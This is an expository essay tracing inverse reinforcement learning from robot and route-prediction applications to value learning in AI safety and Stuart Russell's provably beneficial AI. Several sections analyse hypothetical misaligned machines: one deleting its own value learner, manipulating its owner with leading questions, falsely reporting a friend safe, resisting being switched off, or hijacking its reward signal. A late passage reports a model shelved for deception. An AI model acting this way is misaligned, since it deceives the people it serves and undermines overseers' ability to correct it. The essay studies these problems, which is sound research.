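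Over years of tests, Crusher covered thousands of kilometres with very little human intervention. This shows that its architecture, in which a person can teach the costs that link the sensors to the planner, was good enough for serious fieldwork. The distance doesn't measure how much the learned costs improved on hand-written ones, because it reflects the whole vehicle, including its sensors and planner.

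Ziebart and colleagues, who introduced the maximum-entropy method, wanted to predict what drivers would do rather than replace them. According to slides on Abbeel and Ng's method, the Ziebart team's data covered 25 taxi drivers and over 100,000 miles. Engineers described each stretch of road by features such as its expected travel time, number of lanes and toll, and the method inferred how much weight a driver gives each feature. Bagnell says such models can learn, for example, that a driver will go out of the way to avoid expensive tolls and left turns not protected by a traffic signal.

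The inferred costs can also help predict where a driver is going. Suppose a driver goes to the station on 70% of mornings and to the office on 30%. The main road's cost is 1 unit lower than the side road's on the way to the office, but 2 units higher on the way to the station. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the driver takes the main road with probability 0.73 when going to the office and 0.12 when going to the station. If the driver turns onto the main road, the probability that they are going to the office rises from 0.30 to 0.72.

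Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on trips kept out of the training data. The most likely route under the model shared about 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with about 75% for maximum margin planning and 72% for assuming that everyone takes the fastest route. The learned preferences improved the predictions, but the fastest-route assumption alone achieved most of that accuracy.

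The largest application also involves routes. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function to a road network with hundreds of millions of states, using a similarly large number of recorded trips. As in the parking lot, the destination was given. They had to compress the network and divide it among many computers to make the calculation possible. With their method, the suggested route matched the one people took 16 to 24% more often.

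Many robots of the mid-2020s learn without an inferred reward. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (2025), a model that controls robots doing household chores, learned mainly by reproducing demonstrated actions, and Kieto's simulated driver of 2026 was also trained by behavioral cloning. Other driving systems generate several candidate paths and use a learned scorer to choose one. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* deals with this kind of scorer. The score does the same job as Crusher's cost function, but if engineers compute the training scores from their own rules about collisions and progress, the training involves no inference about what drivers want.

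### The argument from robots to values

Safety researchers pointed to these successes when they discussed how a machine could learn human values. Spielberg and Azaria (2021), in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, describe IRL as a way to align AI with human values by letting it learn from behaviour. They grant that the approach has weaknesses, but add that "AI agents trained via IRL are able to learn reward functions for complex tasks". Put at full strength, the argument would run as follows:

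1. IRL has learned reward functions from people in difficult physical tasks.
2. Human values are a reward function too, only a more complicated one.
3. IRL can therefore learn human values if researchers scale it up.

Spielberg and Azaria assert the first step and come close to the second when they write that the "human preference function" is tremendously complex and almost impossible to model explicitly, but they do not assert the conclusion. They name two weaknesses of ordinary IRL. The first is that the machine adopts the person's reward as its own, so it might want a cup of coffee in the morning. The second is that it assumes the person behaves optimally. The second weakness applies to Ng and Russell's first algorithms but not to the noisy-expert methods. Spielberg and Azaria propose that a human operator approve any action that looks potentially harmful. One advantage, they claim, is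 that the machine would not need to know in detail what people prefer.

They cite Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper as evidence for complex tasks, but it tested only a grid and a simulated highway and did not claim to recover the expert's reward. Later work supports the first step better, though not in every case.

| System | Inferred from people | Supplied by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter, 2006 | Dynamics model | Reward features; weights, adjusted to resemble the pilot's flying; target path |
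| Helicopter, later airshows | Intended path; corrections to the dynamics model | Reward for staying on the path |
| LittleDog | Reward weights | Features; division into levels |
| Robotic car in a parking lot | Reward weights | Types of cost; map; destination |
| Crusher | Cost function | Sensor features; planner; waypoints |
| Taxi routes | Reward weights | Road features; road map |
| Google Maps | Reward function | Road network; destination |

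The helicopter is the most spectacular of these machines but the weakest evidence that IRL learned rewards from people in hard physical tasks. That evidence comes mainly from LittleDog and Crusher. The slides on Abbeel and Ng's method list the helicopter next to LittleDog among the problems that apprenticeship learning solved. This is correct, since apprenticeship learning includes learning a path or a dynamics model, but a reader could easily mistake it for a list of learned rewards.

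Those rewards may share an important feature with human values, in that people can judge examples more easily than they can state the trade-offs behind them. LittleDog's engineers could not write down how to trade off slope against reach, yet a person could mark good footholds in minutes. Similarly, people can often recognise honesty and kindness in a particular case, but they may not be able to say how to weigh one against the other. If so, examples could teach a machine something about these values that a written specification would miss.

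But each learned reward only determines trade-offs within a task that people had already chosen. LittleDog's weights can't be used to decide whether the robot should cross the terrain at all, or a reward learned from taxi drivers to work out why a passenger wants to go to the airport. Human values also have to guide the choice of task. The engineers also knew what to measure. If they had left out the slope of the ground, LittleDog would probably have fallen over and they would have looked for the reason. Spielberg and Azaria imagine a machine that is told to cure cancer and gives everyone tumours so that it can run experiments. Recordings of ordinary medical research would contain no such experiment, and if nobody had included consent among the features, no choice of weights could represent its importance.

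"Scale" can also mean different things. Google Maps shows that IRL can handle an enormous number of states and demonstrations, but they all concern the same decision, how to travel from one known place to another. LittleDog's engineers made the problem manageable by dividing it into levels, and they say they found natural divisions in the control tasks they considered. It isn't obvious that everything people care about can be divided in a comparable way.

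Finally, the engineers could discover a bad reward before it did much harm, by watching the robot fall, comparing the suggested route with the one people drove, or trying the weights in a simulator. During the helicopter flights, the computer had control only while a safety pilot held down a switch on the transmitter. Bagnell writes that it is unreasonable to believe the teacher is an optimal controller for some simple MDP. For this reason, and because rewards are ambiguous, he counts a method as successful if it earns as much reward as the teacher or reproduces the teacher's behaviour, neither of which requires finding the true reward. The robots succeeded by that standard, but a machine that acted on an inferred version of human values in situations nobody had demonstrated would need the right reward, and none of these experiments tested whether the inferred reward was right.

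## Value learning as a named problem in safety research, 2011–2016

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a class of inference methods, whatever the observer then does with the result. Ziebart's team inferred taxi drivers' preferences to predict their routes, and Rust estimated Zurcher's costs without making bus maintenance decisions for him. Both count as IRL. Value learning, by contrast, is a requirement on a powerful machine that acts for people. The machine has to find out what they value, and what it finds has to determine what it does.

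Soares (2015) argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them. People, similarly, understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they don't conclude that contraception is wrong.

Value learning also does not specify what evidence a machine should learn from. The evidence could be demonstrations, labelled examples of good and bad outcomes, or answers to the machine's questions. IRL is therefore one possible way to meet the first half of the requirement, and the safety agendas of 2015 and 2016 proposed several uses for it.

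### An agent that is unsure of its utility function

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) gave the first formal statement of the value learning problem. Dewey was concerned about ordinary reinforcement learning because a very capable agent built to maximise a reward signal does best by taking control of the signal, whatever its designers meant it to represent. His alternative replaces the reward signal with a set of candidate utility functions, each of which scores an entire history, and the agent has to learn which one is right.

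*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, calls Dewey's paper the main work on value learning in AI safety. The post compares a value-learning agent to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs, and so acts on their best guess while trying to find out more.

At each step, Dewey's agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σₕ P(h | past, a) × [ Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h) ]

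In this formula, h is a history of the agent's actions and observations from the first step to the last. The first factor is the probability of that history if the agent takes action a now. The bracket averages the scores that the candidate utility functions U give to the history, weighting each function's score by the function's probability given the evidence in the history. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* describes the same two components, a distribution over utility functions and rules for updating it from what the agent does and observes.

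Ramachandran and Amir's apprentice also averaged over possible rewards, but it had to choose a policy using only the evidence it already had. Dewey's formula includes evidence that the agent has yet to collect, so finding out what someone wants can be worth a delay. Suppose a household robot assigns a 60% chance to its owner wanting tea and a 40% chance to her wanting coffee. Serving tea when she wants it is worth 1, and serving coffee when she wants it is worth 0.5, because the robot makes poor coffee. Serving the wrong drink is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1.

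| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Make tea without asking | 0.6 |
| Ask which drink she wants, then make it | 0.7 |
| Ask "You'd like tea, wouldn't you?", to which she always agrees, and take her answer as proof | 0.9 |
| Ask the same leading question, but give her answer no weight | 0.5 |

Asking the open question is better than guessing. But if the robot takes every "yes" as proof, asking the leading question is better still, because it leaves the robot with the utility function that is easier to satisfy. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) names this problem, sets out conditions under which it arises for some types of agent, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

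In the tea example, the updating rule is at fault. The owner's preference is already fixed, so the choice of question should not change the probability the robot expects to assign to tea after hearing the answer. The leading question raises that expected probability from 0.6 to 1. A correct use of Bayes' theorem would leave it at 0.6 and remove the advantage. Correct updating would not help if the robot could give its owner a real taste for tea. Soares points out that a machine that serves its operator's preferences may rate highly any action that makes those preferences easier to fulfil. Forbidding the machine to influence its operator isn't a solution, since every question has some influence.

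Dewey's formula also requires a source for P(U | h). When the history includes a person's behaviour, Bayesian IRL can compute it from a prior over rewards and a model of how people choose. The robot would then be subject to all the ambiguities of IRL, including the choice of a noise model.

### Problems that the robots never had

Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced his paper as the last of six describing the institute's research agenda, and a workshop on AI ethics accepted a revised version in 2016.

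Soares begins with attempts to write the goal down directly. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested training a system to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then having a more intelligent machine produce as much of it as possible. Soares replies that the machine would do best by manufacturing vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged. If the programmers required real people, the machine could drug them, and if the programmers banned drugs, it could stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains.

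A program can learn to recognise a cat in a video from labelled examples, even though nobody can write down a rule for doing so. Soares considers teaching a machine values the same way. People would label outcomes as good or bad, and the machine would learn to rate new ones. He finds three difficulties with this approach.

The machine may have an incentive to remove its own value learner. Suppose it currently rates a world full of smiling animatronics at 100 and a world of happy people at 70. If it keeps learning, new labels will lower the first rating, and it will produce happy people. If it deletes the learning code, it will produce animatronics. It chooses using its current ratings, so deletion wins by 100 to 70. Programmers could protect the code, but Soares doubts that this would hold against a system able to model itself. The machine's goals would have to make removal unattractive even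 when it is possible, and he knew of no complete proposal for this. Dewey's formula does better because it scores plans using later evidence. The household robot loses 0.1 if it gives up the chance to ask. LittleDog, the walking robot, had no such option. Its engineers fitted its reward weights to a person's advice, and it could choose only how to cross the terrain.

The second difficulty is ontology identification, which means finding what the training labels refer to after the machine has changed its model of the world. Soares's example is a machine built to produce diamond. The programmers think in terms of atoms, so they label each outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine then discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but doesn't have atoms as basic objects, so the classifier trained on those labels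 detects no carbon.

Suppose the machine gives the nuclear model a probability of 99.9%, and 0.1% to a model in which carbon atoms are fundamental. One plan yields a tonne of diamond if the nuclear model is right and nothing otherwise. Another yields one small diamond if carbon atoms are fundamental and nothing otherwise. The classifier scores both plans at zero under the nuclear model, so only the 0.1% case affects the choice, and the machine picks the second plan, which will almost certainly produce no diamond.

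Crusher's engineers faced a mild version of this when they replaced a sensor and had to check the costs again, but they had chosen the features themselves and understood both sensors. Soares considers a machine that revises its own model of physics, possibly into a form its programmers have never seen. He suggests that it might reinterpret its old training data whenever it finds a better model, but says that formalising this would need new ideas. The problem is also harder for values than for diamond, which has an agreed definition in terms of protons.

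Soares calls the third difficulty unforeseen inductions, in which the machine learns a rule that fits every label but isn't the one people had in mind. He illustrates it with a parable about a program trained to spot tanks hidden in woods. The pictures without tanks were taken on a sunny day and those with tanks on a cloudy one, so the program learned to measure brightness. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a later MIRI agenda, cites the same 1992 article for the story but has Soviet tanks in the sun and American tanks under cloud. This discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the story as history. The agenda also reports a first-hand case from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. A classifier in his laboratory identified bugs on microscope slides with great accuracy by the size of the bubbles, which varied with the day each slide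 was made.

Training examples for human values might show happy people and suffering people but no animatronic figure labelled worthless, because nobody would think to include one. A test set written by the same people would probably have the same gap. The machine could ask about cases its data leave ambiguous, but it would need to know which of them matter. Soares imagines a machine that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest.

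### What the agendas asked of inverse reinforcement learning

A machine with a good model of people could work out for itself that they care more about brains than about breezes. Soares therefore considers a "do what I mean" design, which models the operator, extracts the operator's preferences from the model, and uses them to rate outcomes. He says that Ng and Russell's IRL methods can be seen as an approach of this kind, and that further work on IRL may be a good start.

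He also gives a case that existing IRL does not handle. An operator's friend has to go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. In both cases it reports that the friend is safe, and the operator believes it. The second course looks better based on what the operator observes, but most people would be horrified by it if they knew the facts.

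Ng and Russell's rewards depend on the state of the world, including where the friend really is, but their model assumes that the agent sees the whole state. An observer using it would see an operator calmly enjoying a better life while a friend is in danger, and would infer that the operator doesn't mind. To avoid this mistake, the observer has to model the operator's false belief as well as the reward.

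Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) brought IRL to a much larger audience with *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Their list of priorities, first published in 2015, was the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. They explain that engineers can sometimes prove that a system meets its formal requirements if its environment satisfies certain assumptions. But such a proof cannot show that the requirements are the right ones, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial". They suggest IRL as a possible way to learn preferences that nobody can write down reliably.

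Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, quote that agenda's description of IRL, in which a system "infers the preferences of another rational or nearly rational actor", and argue that this is not enough for ethical behaviour. In one example, a shopper can buy a trinket for $30 that is worth $60 to them, or steal it and face a penalty of 100 if caught. Buying is worth 30 and stealing is worth 60 minus 100 times the chance of being caught, so stealing is the better choice whenever that chance is below 30%. A machine that infers its values from such a shopper will learn to shoplift. The objection holds against any method that takes one person's behaviour as its only standard, because the judgement that theft is wrong would have to come from somewhere else.

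Arnold and colleagues also point out that people can follow the same norm through actions that look different. When a patient is in pain, one person may call a nurse while another holds the patient's hand. Arnold and colleagues would rather build legal and moral principles into the system explicitly, so that people can inspect and correct them. That makes the system easier to hold to account, but it brings back the difficulty of writing the principles down.

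Can Eren Sezener made the most direct use of IRL, proposing in 2015 a general framework for estimating a person's values from their behaviour. Sezener considered human values too complex to formalise by hand, so all of them had to be inferred. Soares and Russell's group were more cautious and treated IRL as a promising line of research.

The two agendas of 2016 gave IRL less prominence. None of the eight topics that Taylor and colleagues list is IRL, though one, robust imitation of people doing complex tasks, is close to apprenticeship learning. Another topic addresses Soares's problem of unforeseen inductions. A learner would keep every hypothesis that fits its data and ask the user about cases where those hypotheses give different answers. In the tank story, the user's answer about a picture of an American tank in sunshine would eliminate the brightness rule.

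Taylor and colleagues want guarantees that after some period the system makes no significant mistakes. They explain that existing guarantees usually assume either a very simple set of hypotheses or new cases drawn from the same source as the old ones. The second assumption fails if the Soviets start to disguise their tanks in response to the classifier. It would also fail for a value learner whose actions change the situations it faces.

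*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out to identify problems that researchers could test on the systems of the day. It describes an office cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because doing so is faster than going around it. A designer can penalise broken vases, but cannot penalise every kind of damage a robot might do individually. One answer is to penalise any change to the environment, but the designer must then define what counts as a change.

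IRL also appears in their proposals for avoiding side effects. Side effects matter because they harm people's interests, so a robot that understood those interests could avoid the harm. Amodei and colleagues cite cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine work together towards the person's goals, but judge that practical systems with a rich enough model of people are "still a long way away". They also suggest leaving the robot uncertain about its reward, with a prior that random changes are more likely to be bad than good, which gives it a reason to leave the vase alone even before it has learned anything about vases.

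### Ambitious and narrow value learning

In 2015 Paul Christiano, later a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, distinguished ambitious from narrow value learning. An ambitious value learner learns a person's preferences about long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. It might spend years on projects the person would never have thought of. A narrow value learner learns the smaller goals a person is currently pursuing, such as arranging a meeting for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct mistakes the person would recognise, but it doesn't replace the person's plans with very different ones.

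The robotics methods were narrow in this sense. People had already chosen the task, such as parking in a given space, and the robot learned only how they wanted it done. The success of these methods is therefore evidence that narrow value learning can work, but only weak evidence that ambitious value learning can.

*What is ambitious value learning?* describes ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise, and connects it closely with IRL. This is appealing because small errors in a handwritten objective can have bad results, and machine learning is good at using data to find the right hypothesis among a vast number. But the learner would need to do better than the people it learns from, and Christiano objected that this requires an accurate account of their errors.

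Behaviour also shows what people value only in situations they have been in. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) uses the term "value generalization problem" for the task of predicting the rest of a person's values. It argues that values have a rational structure, so a machine can infer some of them from others as well as from behaviour, and that representing values as simple utility functions has obscured this structure.

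Soares makes a distinction similar to Christiano's. A "do what I mean" design may be enough for a concrete goal, such as curing cancer and then waiting for instructions, but it may not be enough for "do what I would want, if I had more knowledge and time to think", because the operators themselves don't know what they would want. A machine could search for moral arguments that would change their minds, but a powerful search might find arguments that are extremely persuasive and wrong. Asking the operators to judge an argument wouldn't help if hearing it had already convinced them.

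Even with a concrete goal such as curing cancer, a machine needs some knowledge of property and consent, or it might steal resources and kidnap test subjects. Christiano's narrow learner is partly protected against such mistakes because it stays close to what the person would do anyway. It loses that protection as it gets better at finding plans its programmers never imagined, and Soares sees that ability as the reason to build a superintelligent machine at all.

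## Stuart Russell's path from inverse reinforcement learning to provably beneficial AI

Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998 to explain natural behaviour and to train machines from demonstrations. About sixteen years later he began to argue that it could help people keep control of powerful AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he says that until around 2013 he shared the field's view that a machine is intelligent if it achieves the objectives people give it. He says giving machines objectives works while they are weak, because people can reset a machine that has a bad objective and try again. If the machine is more intelligent than people, he says, giving it a bad objective would be like starting a chess match against it that people would lose.

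Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports that in 2014 Russell was on the Paris metro, learning Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* for a choir rehearsal, when it struck him that the purpose of AI should be the overall quality of human experience. He didn't know how a machine could find out what that was. A few months later he talked about inverse reinforcement learning with Nick Bostrom at a meeting in the German foreign ministry, and realised that a machine could use it to learn what people prefer.

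These recollections came years later, but his publications show the same order, with the problem first and the method second. In November 2014 he commented on a discussion of "the myth of AI" at Edge, a website where scientists publish short essays. He called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" but proposed no way to achieve it. In a 2015 essay for Edge he named a form of IRL as "one possibility". In April 2015, in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he described it as one answer.

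The essay admits that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, and that nobody knew how far a more capable machine would magnify small errors in the values it had learned. Russell was optimistic partly because books and films record so much human behaviour, and partly because companies would lose money if their robots misjudged people. His example in the interview is a domestic robot that cooks the cat because the fridge is empty. His main argument grew out of another suggestion, that machines should have very broad priors over human values and be averse to risk. Such a machine would question people at length, and study their literature and history, before it did anything serious.

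Funding followed quickly. In *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, Kumar (2016) describes a $342,727 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. The project centered on "a cooperative, game-theoretic extension" of IRL, which Russell's group published in 2016 as a game between a person and a robot. The project also had to allow for human limitations. According to its summary, a machine shouldn't conclude that people don't care about curing cancer just because they haven't yet done it. In the summer of 2016, the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, gave over $5.5 million for a Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Russell.

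### From a wrong objective to a machine that asks

In the usual approach, which Russell calls the standard model, people specify an objective and the machine optimises it. In the 2014 comment he gives a mathematical reason why this goes wrong. If the objective depends on only some of the variables a machine controls, the machine will often push the others to extreme values.

Suppose a controller divides 10 units of heat between a living room and a greenhouse. The owner values x units in the living room and y in the greenhouse at √x + √y, but the engineer wrote down only √x. The heat starts evenly divided.

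| Heat the controller can move | Living room, greenhouse | Written objective | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 2 units | 7, 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| All of it | 10, 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

As the controller becomes more capable, it scores higher on its own measure but leaves the owner worse off. A capable enough machine would also resist correction, because it can't achieve its objective if it is switched off. Russell usually illustrates this with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

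Russell's main real-life example is social media. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a paper he wrote after his book, he argues that algorithms built to maximise clicks learn to change users' preferences so that their clicks become more predictable. He cites a magazine article he co-wrote and says only that the effect may be contributing to polarisation, so the example illustrates his argument better than it supports it.

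Russell thinks nobody can write a complete objective, because people don't fully know their own preferences. For example, he has never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he doesn't know whether he would like it.

Behaviour can supply some of the missing information. A robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning learns something about how much she values coffee. In 2015 Russell ruled out the robot coming to want coffee itself, a worry that Spielberg and Azaria later raised. The robot learns what people value so that it can help them get it. Russell also counts speech as behaviour. A request for coffee is evidence that the person would rather have coffee than not, other things being equal, so if the nearest cup is 250 miles away across a desert, the robot should come back and offer tea.

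A machine that knows it might be wrong about its objective can gain by asking permission before it acts and by letting people stop it, because their objections are evidence of what they want. A machine that is certain of its objective never has a reason to ask. Uncertainty makes this difference only while the machine can still learn from people. Russell points out that without further evidence, it can pursue the average of the possible objectives as if it were certain, as Ramachandran and Amir's apprentice does.

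The same reasoning suggests an answer to Dewey's worry about machines that seize control of their reward signal. In his January 2017 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell treats the signal as a human action that carries information about the true reward. A machine that hijacked the signal would lose that information and gain no true reward.

In slides from 2019, also titled *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell argues that a machine this uncertain can still fetch the coffee and leave everything else as it was. Leaving things alone is usually safe, he says, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. This argument works for small errands, but a machine asked to cure a disease or run a company would have to change many things whose value it is uncertain about.

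### The three principles

Russell condensed the argument into three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise what people want as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what that is, and it learns from human behaviour. He used them in a 2016 talk (slides in Russell, *AI*), and they were the subject of his 2017 TED talk, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI announced in *Stuart Russell at TED 2017* (2017). The principles, whose wording changed along the way, reached a wide readership with *Human Compatible* in 2019.

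| | What the machine serves | Status of human behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, 2016 and January 2017 | Human values | The best source of information |
| Talk, early 2019 | Human preferences | The source of information |
| *Human Compatible*, 2019 | Human preferences | The ultimate source of information |

In the book, Russell explains why he switched to "preferences". In economics and AI, value means how desirable something is, "from pizza to paradise", but many readers took him to mean moral principles. The word "ultimate" fits his broad idea of behaviour, which covers everything people have ever done, said, written or filmed, so a machine that learns from a novel is still learning from behaviour, though indirectly.

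In *Book Review* (2020), Scott Alexander values *Human Compatible* partly as proof that top scientists now consider AI safety worth writing books about. Russell revised the opening chapters of the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig to say that the standard model is wrong. He conceded in 2020 that the technical chapters still assumed that model because researchers had not yet developed the methods to replace it.

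### What "provably" can mean

King (2020), reporting a talk by Russell, describes the principles as informal, but a proof needs something more exact. In the 2015 interview, Russell called the phrase "provably aligned" deliberately provocative because it joins two ideas that seem incompatible. He hoped to prove that a machine that got the basics of human values right could not do much harm, even if it misunderstood some details.

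Russell's model was the engineering of safety-critical systems such as air traffic control software. Engineers make cautious assumptions about the physical world, for example only that aeroplanes accelerate within certain limits, and prove that no collision can happen under those assumptions. The proof then holds for real aeroplanes as long as they stay within the limits.

Suppose a car's brakes can slow it by at least 5 metres per second every second. Ignoring reaction time, the car can stop from 20 metres per second within 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. This proves that a program that always keeps 40 metres of clear road ahead at that speed will never hit a stationary obstacle. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, and it would need 100 metres to stop. The theorem would still be correct, but it wouldn't guarantee safety on that road because its assumption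 about the brakes would be false.

The 2017 slides apply this pattern to human preferences. Researchers define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, and try to prove that the person is better off with the robot than without it. They make the formal problem more realistic step by step. "Provably beneficial" is therefore a claim about a model of the person and the world, and someone still has to check that the model fits the real ones.

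The later paper reports one such result: a robot that solves the 2016 game has non-negative value to the person, under certain assumptions about its prior. One assumption concerns the prior's support, the set of rewards to which it gives a nonzero probability. For example, a household robot might consider only two possibilities, that its owner wants tea or that she wants coffee, when in fact she wants to be left alone. Bayes' theorem can't raise a probability of zero, so the robot can never learn this from her behaviour, and it could solve the game perfectly and still interrupt her.

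In his 2016 slides, Russell also said that IRL already had theorems for "probably approximately aligned learning", a pun on the learning theory term "probably approximately correct". Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is the obvious example, and it is also conditional, because it assumes that the expert's reward uses only the listed features.

### Whether behaviour reveals preferences

Russell uses Go champion Lee Sedol's 2016 loss to the program AlphaGo to show that a machine must understand people's limitations before it can interpret what they do. An observer who assumed that Lee was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. Stuart Armstrong goes further and argues that behaviour alone can't separate a person's preferences from their errors.

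Russell grants the logical point, and in the podcast he illustrates it by imagining that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game, but chose so badly that he kept playing winning moves and looked delighted by mistake. Russell objects that this makes the word "preference" meaningless. If someone resigns whenever they could deliver an obvious checkmate, it makes no sense to say that they want to win. He therefore assumes a "minimal rationality", meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Under this assumption, someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money.

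This assumption is reasonable for checkmates and banknotes, but people also make mistakes when the choice is easy. A smoker who has resolved to quit knows how to refuse a cigarette but may accept it anyway. Russell lists weakness of will among the ways people depart from rationality, and in such cases even an easy choice may be misleading evidence of what the person wants.

The departure Russell considers most important is that people choose from the few options left open by their earlier commitments. When he answered a podcaster's questions, for example, an observer shouldn't have inferred that he preferred this to protesting about climate change. He had agreed to do the interview, and the alternatives hardly occurred to him. An IRL algorithm that compared his action with everything he could physically have done would get his preferences badly wrong.

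Preferences also change, sometimes because a machine changed them. Russell suggests that machines could learn people's "meta-preferences", their views on which ways of changing preferences are acceptable. In the later paper he still lists this as an open problem, along with how to keep a machine from making people easier to satisfy.

### Whose preferences count

In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, recounts telling Russell that humanity has no single set of values to align a machine with. Russell replied that nobody he knows in the field disagrees. He wants machines to predict what life each person would prefer, using billions of separate models if necessary. A machine that maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would then act on Chinese preferences when its choice affected only Chinese people, and on American ones when it affected only Americans. Where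 preferences conflict, somebody has to make a trade-off, whether it is a machine or the United Nations.

This answers the objection that Russell would install his own values. It also addresses Arnold and colleagues' shoplifter example, since the machine must count the shopkeeper's preferences too. But adding people's utilities requires a common scale, which can't be inferred from choices alone. Suppose a machine infers that a late concert raises Ann's utility by 3 and lowers Bob's by 2, so it allows the concert. Bob would make the same choices if all his utilities were twice as large and he were half as reliable in acting on them. The concert would then lower his utility by 4, and the machine should cancel it. Russell lists comparing utilities between people as another open problem.

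Malicious preferences are harder to handle without building in values. The 2019 slides propose giving no weight to sadism, envy and pride. Many people would agree, but this is a moral judgement by the designers that a machine could not simply infer from people's behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises a more general difficulty. It identifies assumptions behind most alignment research, including that an aligned machine should satisfy preferences and, where several people are involved, aggregate them. It cites IRL as an example of an approach that relies on such assumptions.

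### Melanie Mitchell's doubt

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell questions whether machines can learn ethical ideas through IRL. In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a December 2022 column in Quanta Magazine, she argues that kindness and good behaviour depend on context far more than anything machines have learned through IRL so far. For example, people want an assistant to be truthful, but also to keep secrets, avoid insults and sometimes withhold a fact to protect someone. She thinks a machine would first need humanlike concepts, which she regards as AI's most important open problem.

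Russell had given a partial reply three years earlier in *Human Compatible*. He wants machines to bring people the right pizza and not destroy the human race, rather than to have ethics for resolving moral dilemmas. He thinks a machine could get most dilemmas wrong without causing a catastrophe. That lowers the standard a machine has to meet, but it still needs concepts such as tact and deceit, because a machine that can't tell them apart will also predict badly which life a person would prefer.

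More fundamentally, Mitchell also doubts that anyone could insert a goal into a generally intelligent machine, because human intelligence develops together with its goals, in a particular society. If she is right, Russell's approach has the same problem as the standard model. His machine is uncertain about what people prefer, but its designers still have to give it the aim of serving those preferences.

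### Russell on language models in 2026

In 2015 Russell described books, films and the web as an incredible resource for learning human values. In February 2026 he called training language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe" and said that companies couldn't fix this by adding safety measures afterwards, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). The two statements are compatible because a machine of the kind he proposes would treat text as evidence of what people want, whereas a language model is first trained to continue text. That training resembles behavioural cloning more than IRL and doesn't give the model the aim of serving the people who wrote the text.

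At the same event he compared the AI industry with European nuclear plants, which must keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million per year. He said engineers at AI companies had privately put the chance of human extinction at 60 or 70%, and that the industry was therefore "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". The estimates are hearsay, and even 70% is about 7 million times the nuclear limit, less than the factor he gave.

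He doesn't believe that language models are close to general intelligence. In Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, an interview from the same month, he says he never accepted the argument that larger models and more computing power would be enough to get there. His more immediate fear is misuse. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports his warning in November that freely downloadable models could amount to weapons in billions of hands within a year, because users can strip out the safeguards.

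Russell also demands proof of safety from companies. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for a slower pace of development, Russell compared this to approaching a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he says developers should be allowed to proceed only after showing that their systems have the necessary safety properties, as aircraft makers must. He credits Amodei with asking for the same thing in his essay.

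A few weeks later OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he regrets having used the term "alignment" in 2014 because it leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. Although the headline sounds like a retreat from his own programme, he had said much the same in 2019, when he told the podcast that building in the right objective was fundamentally impossible.

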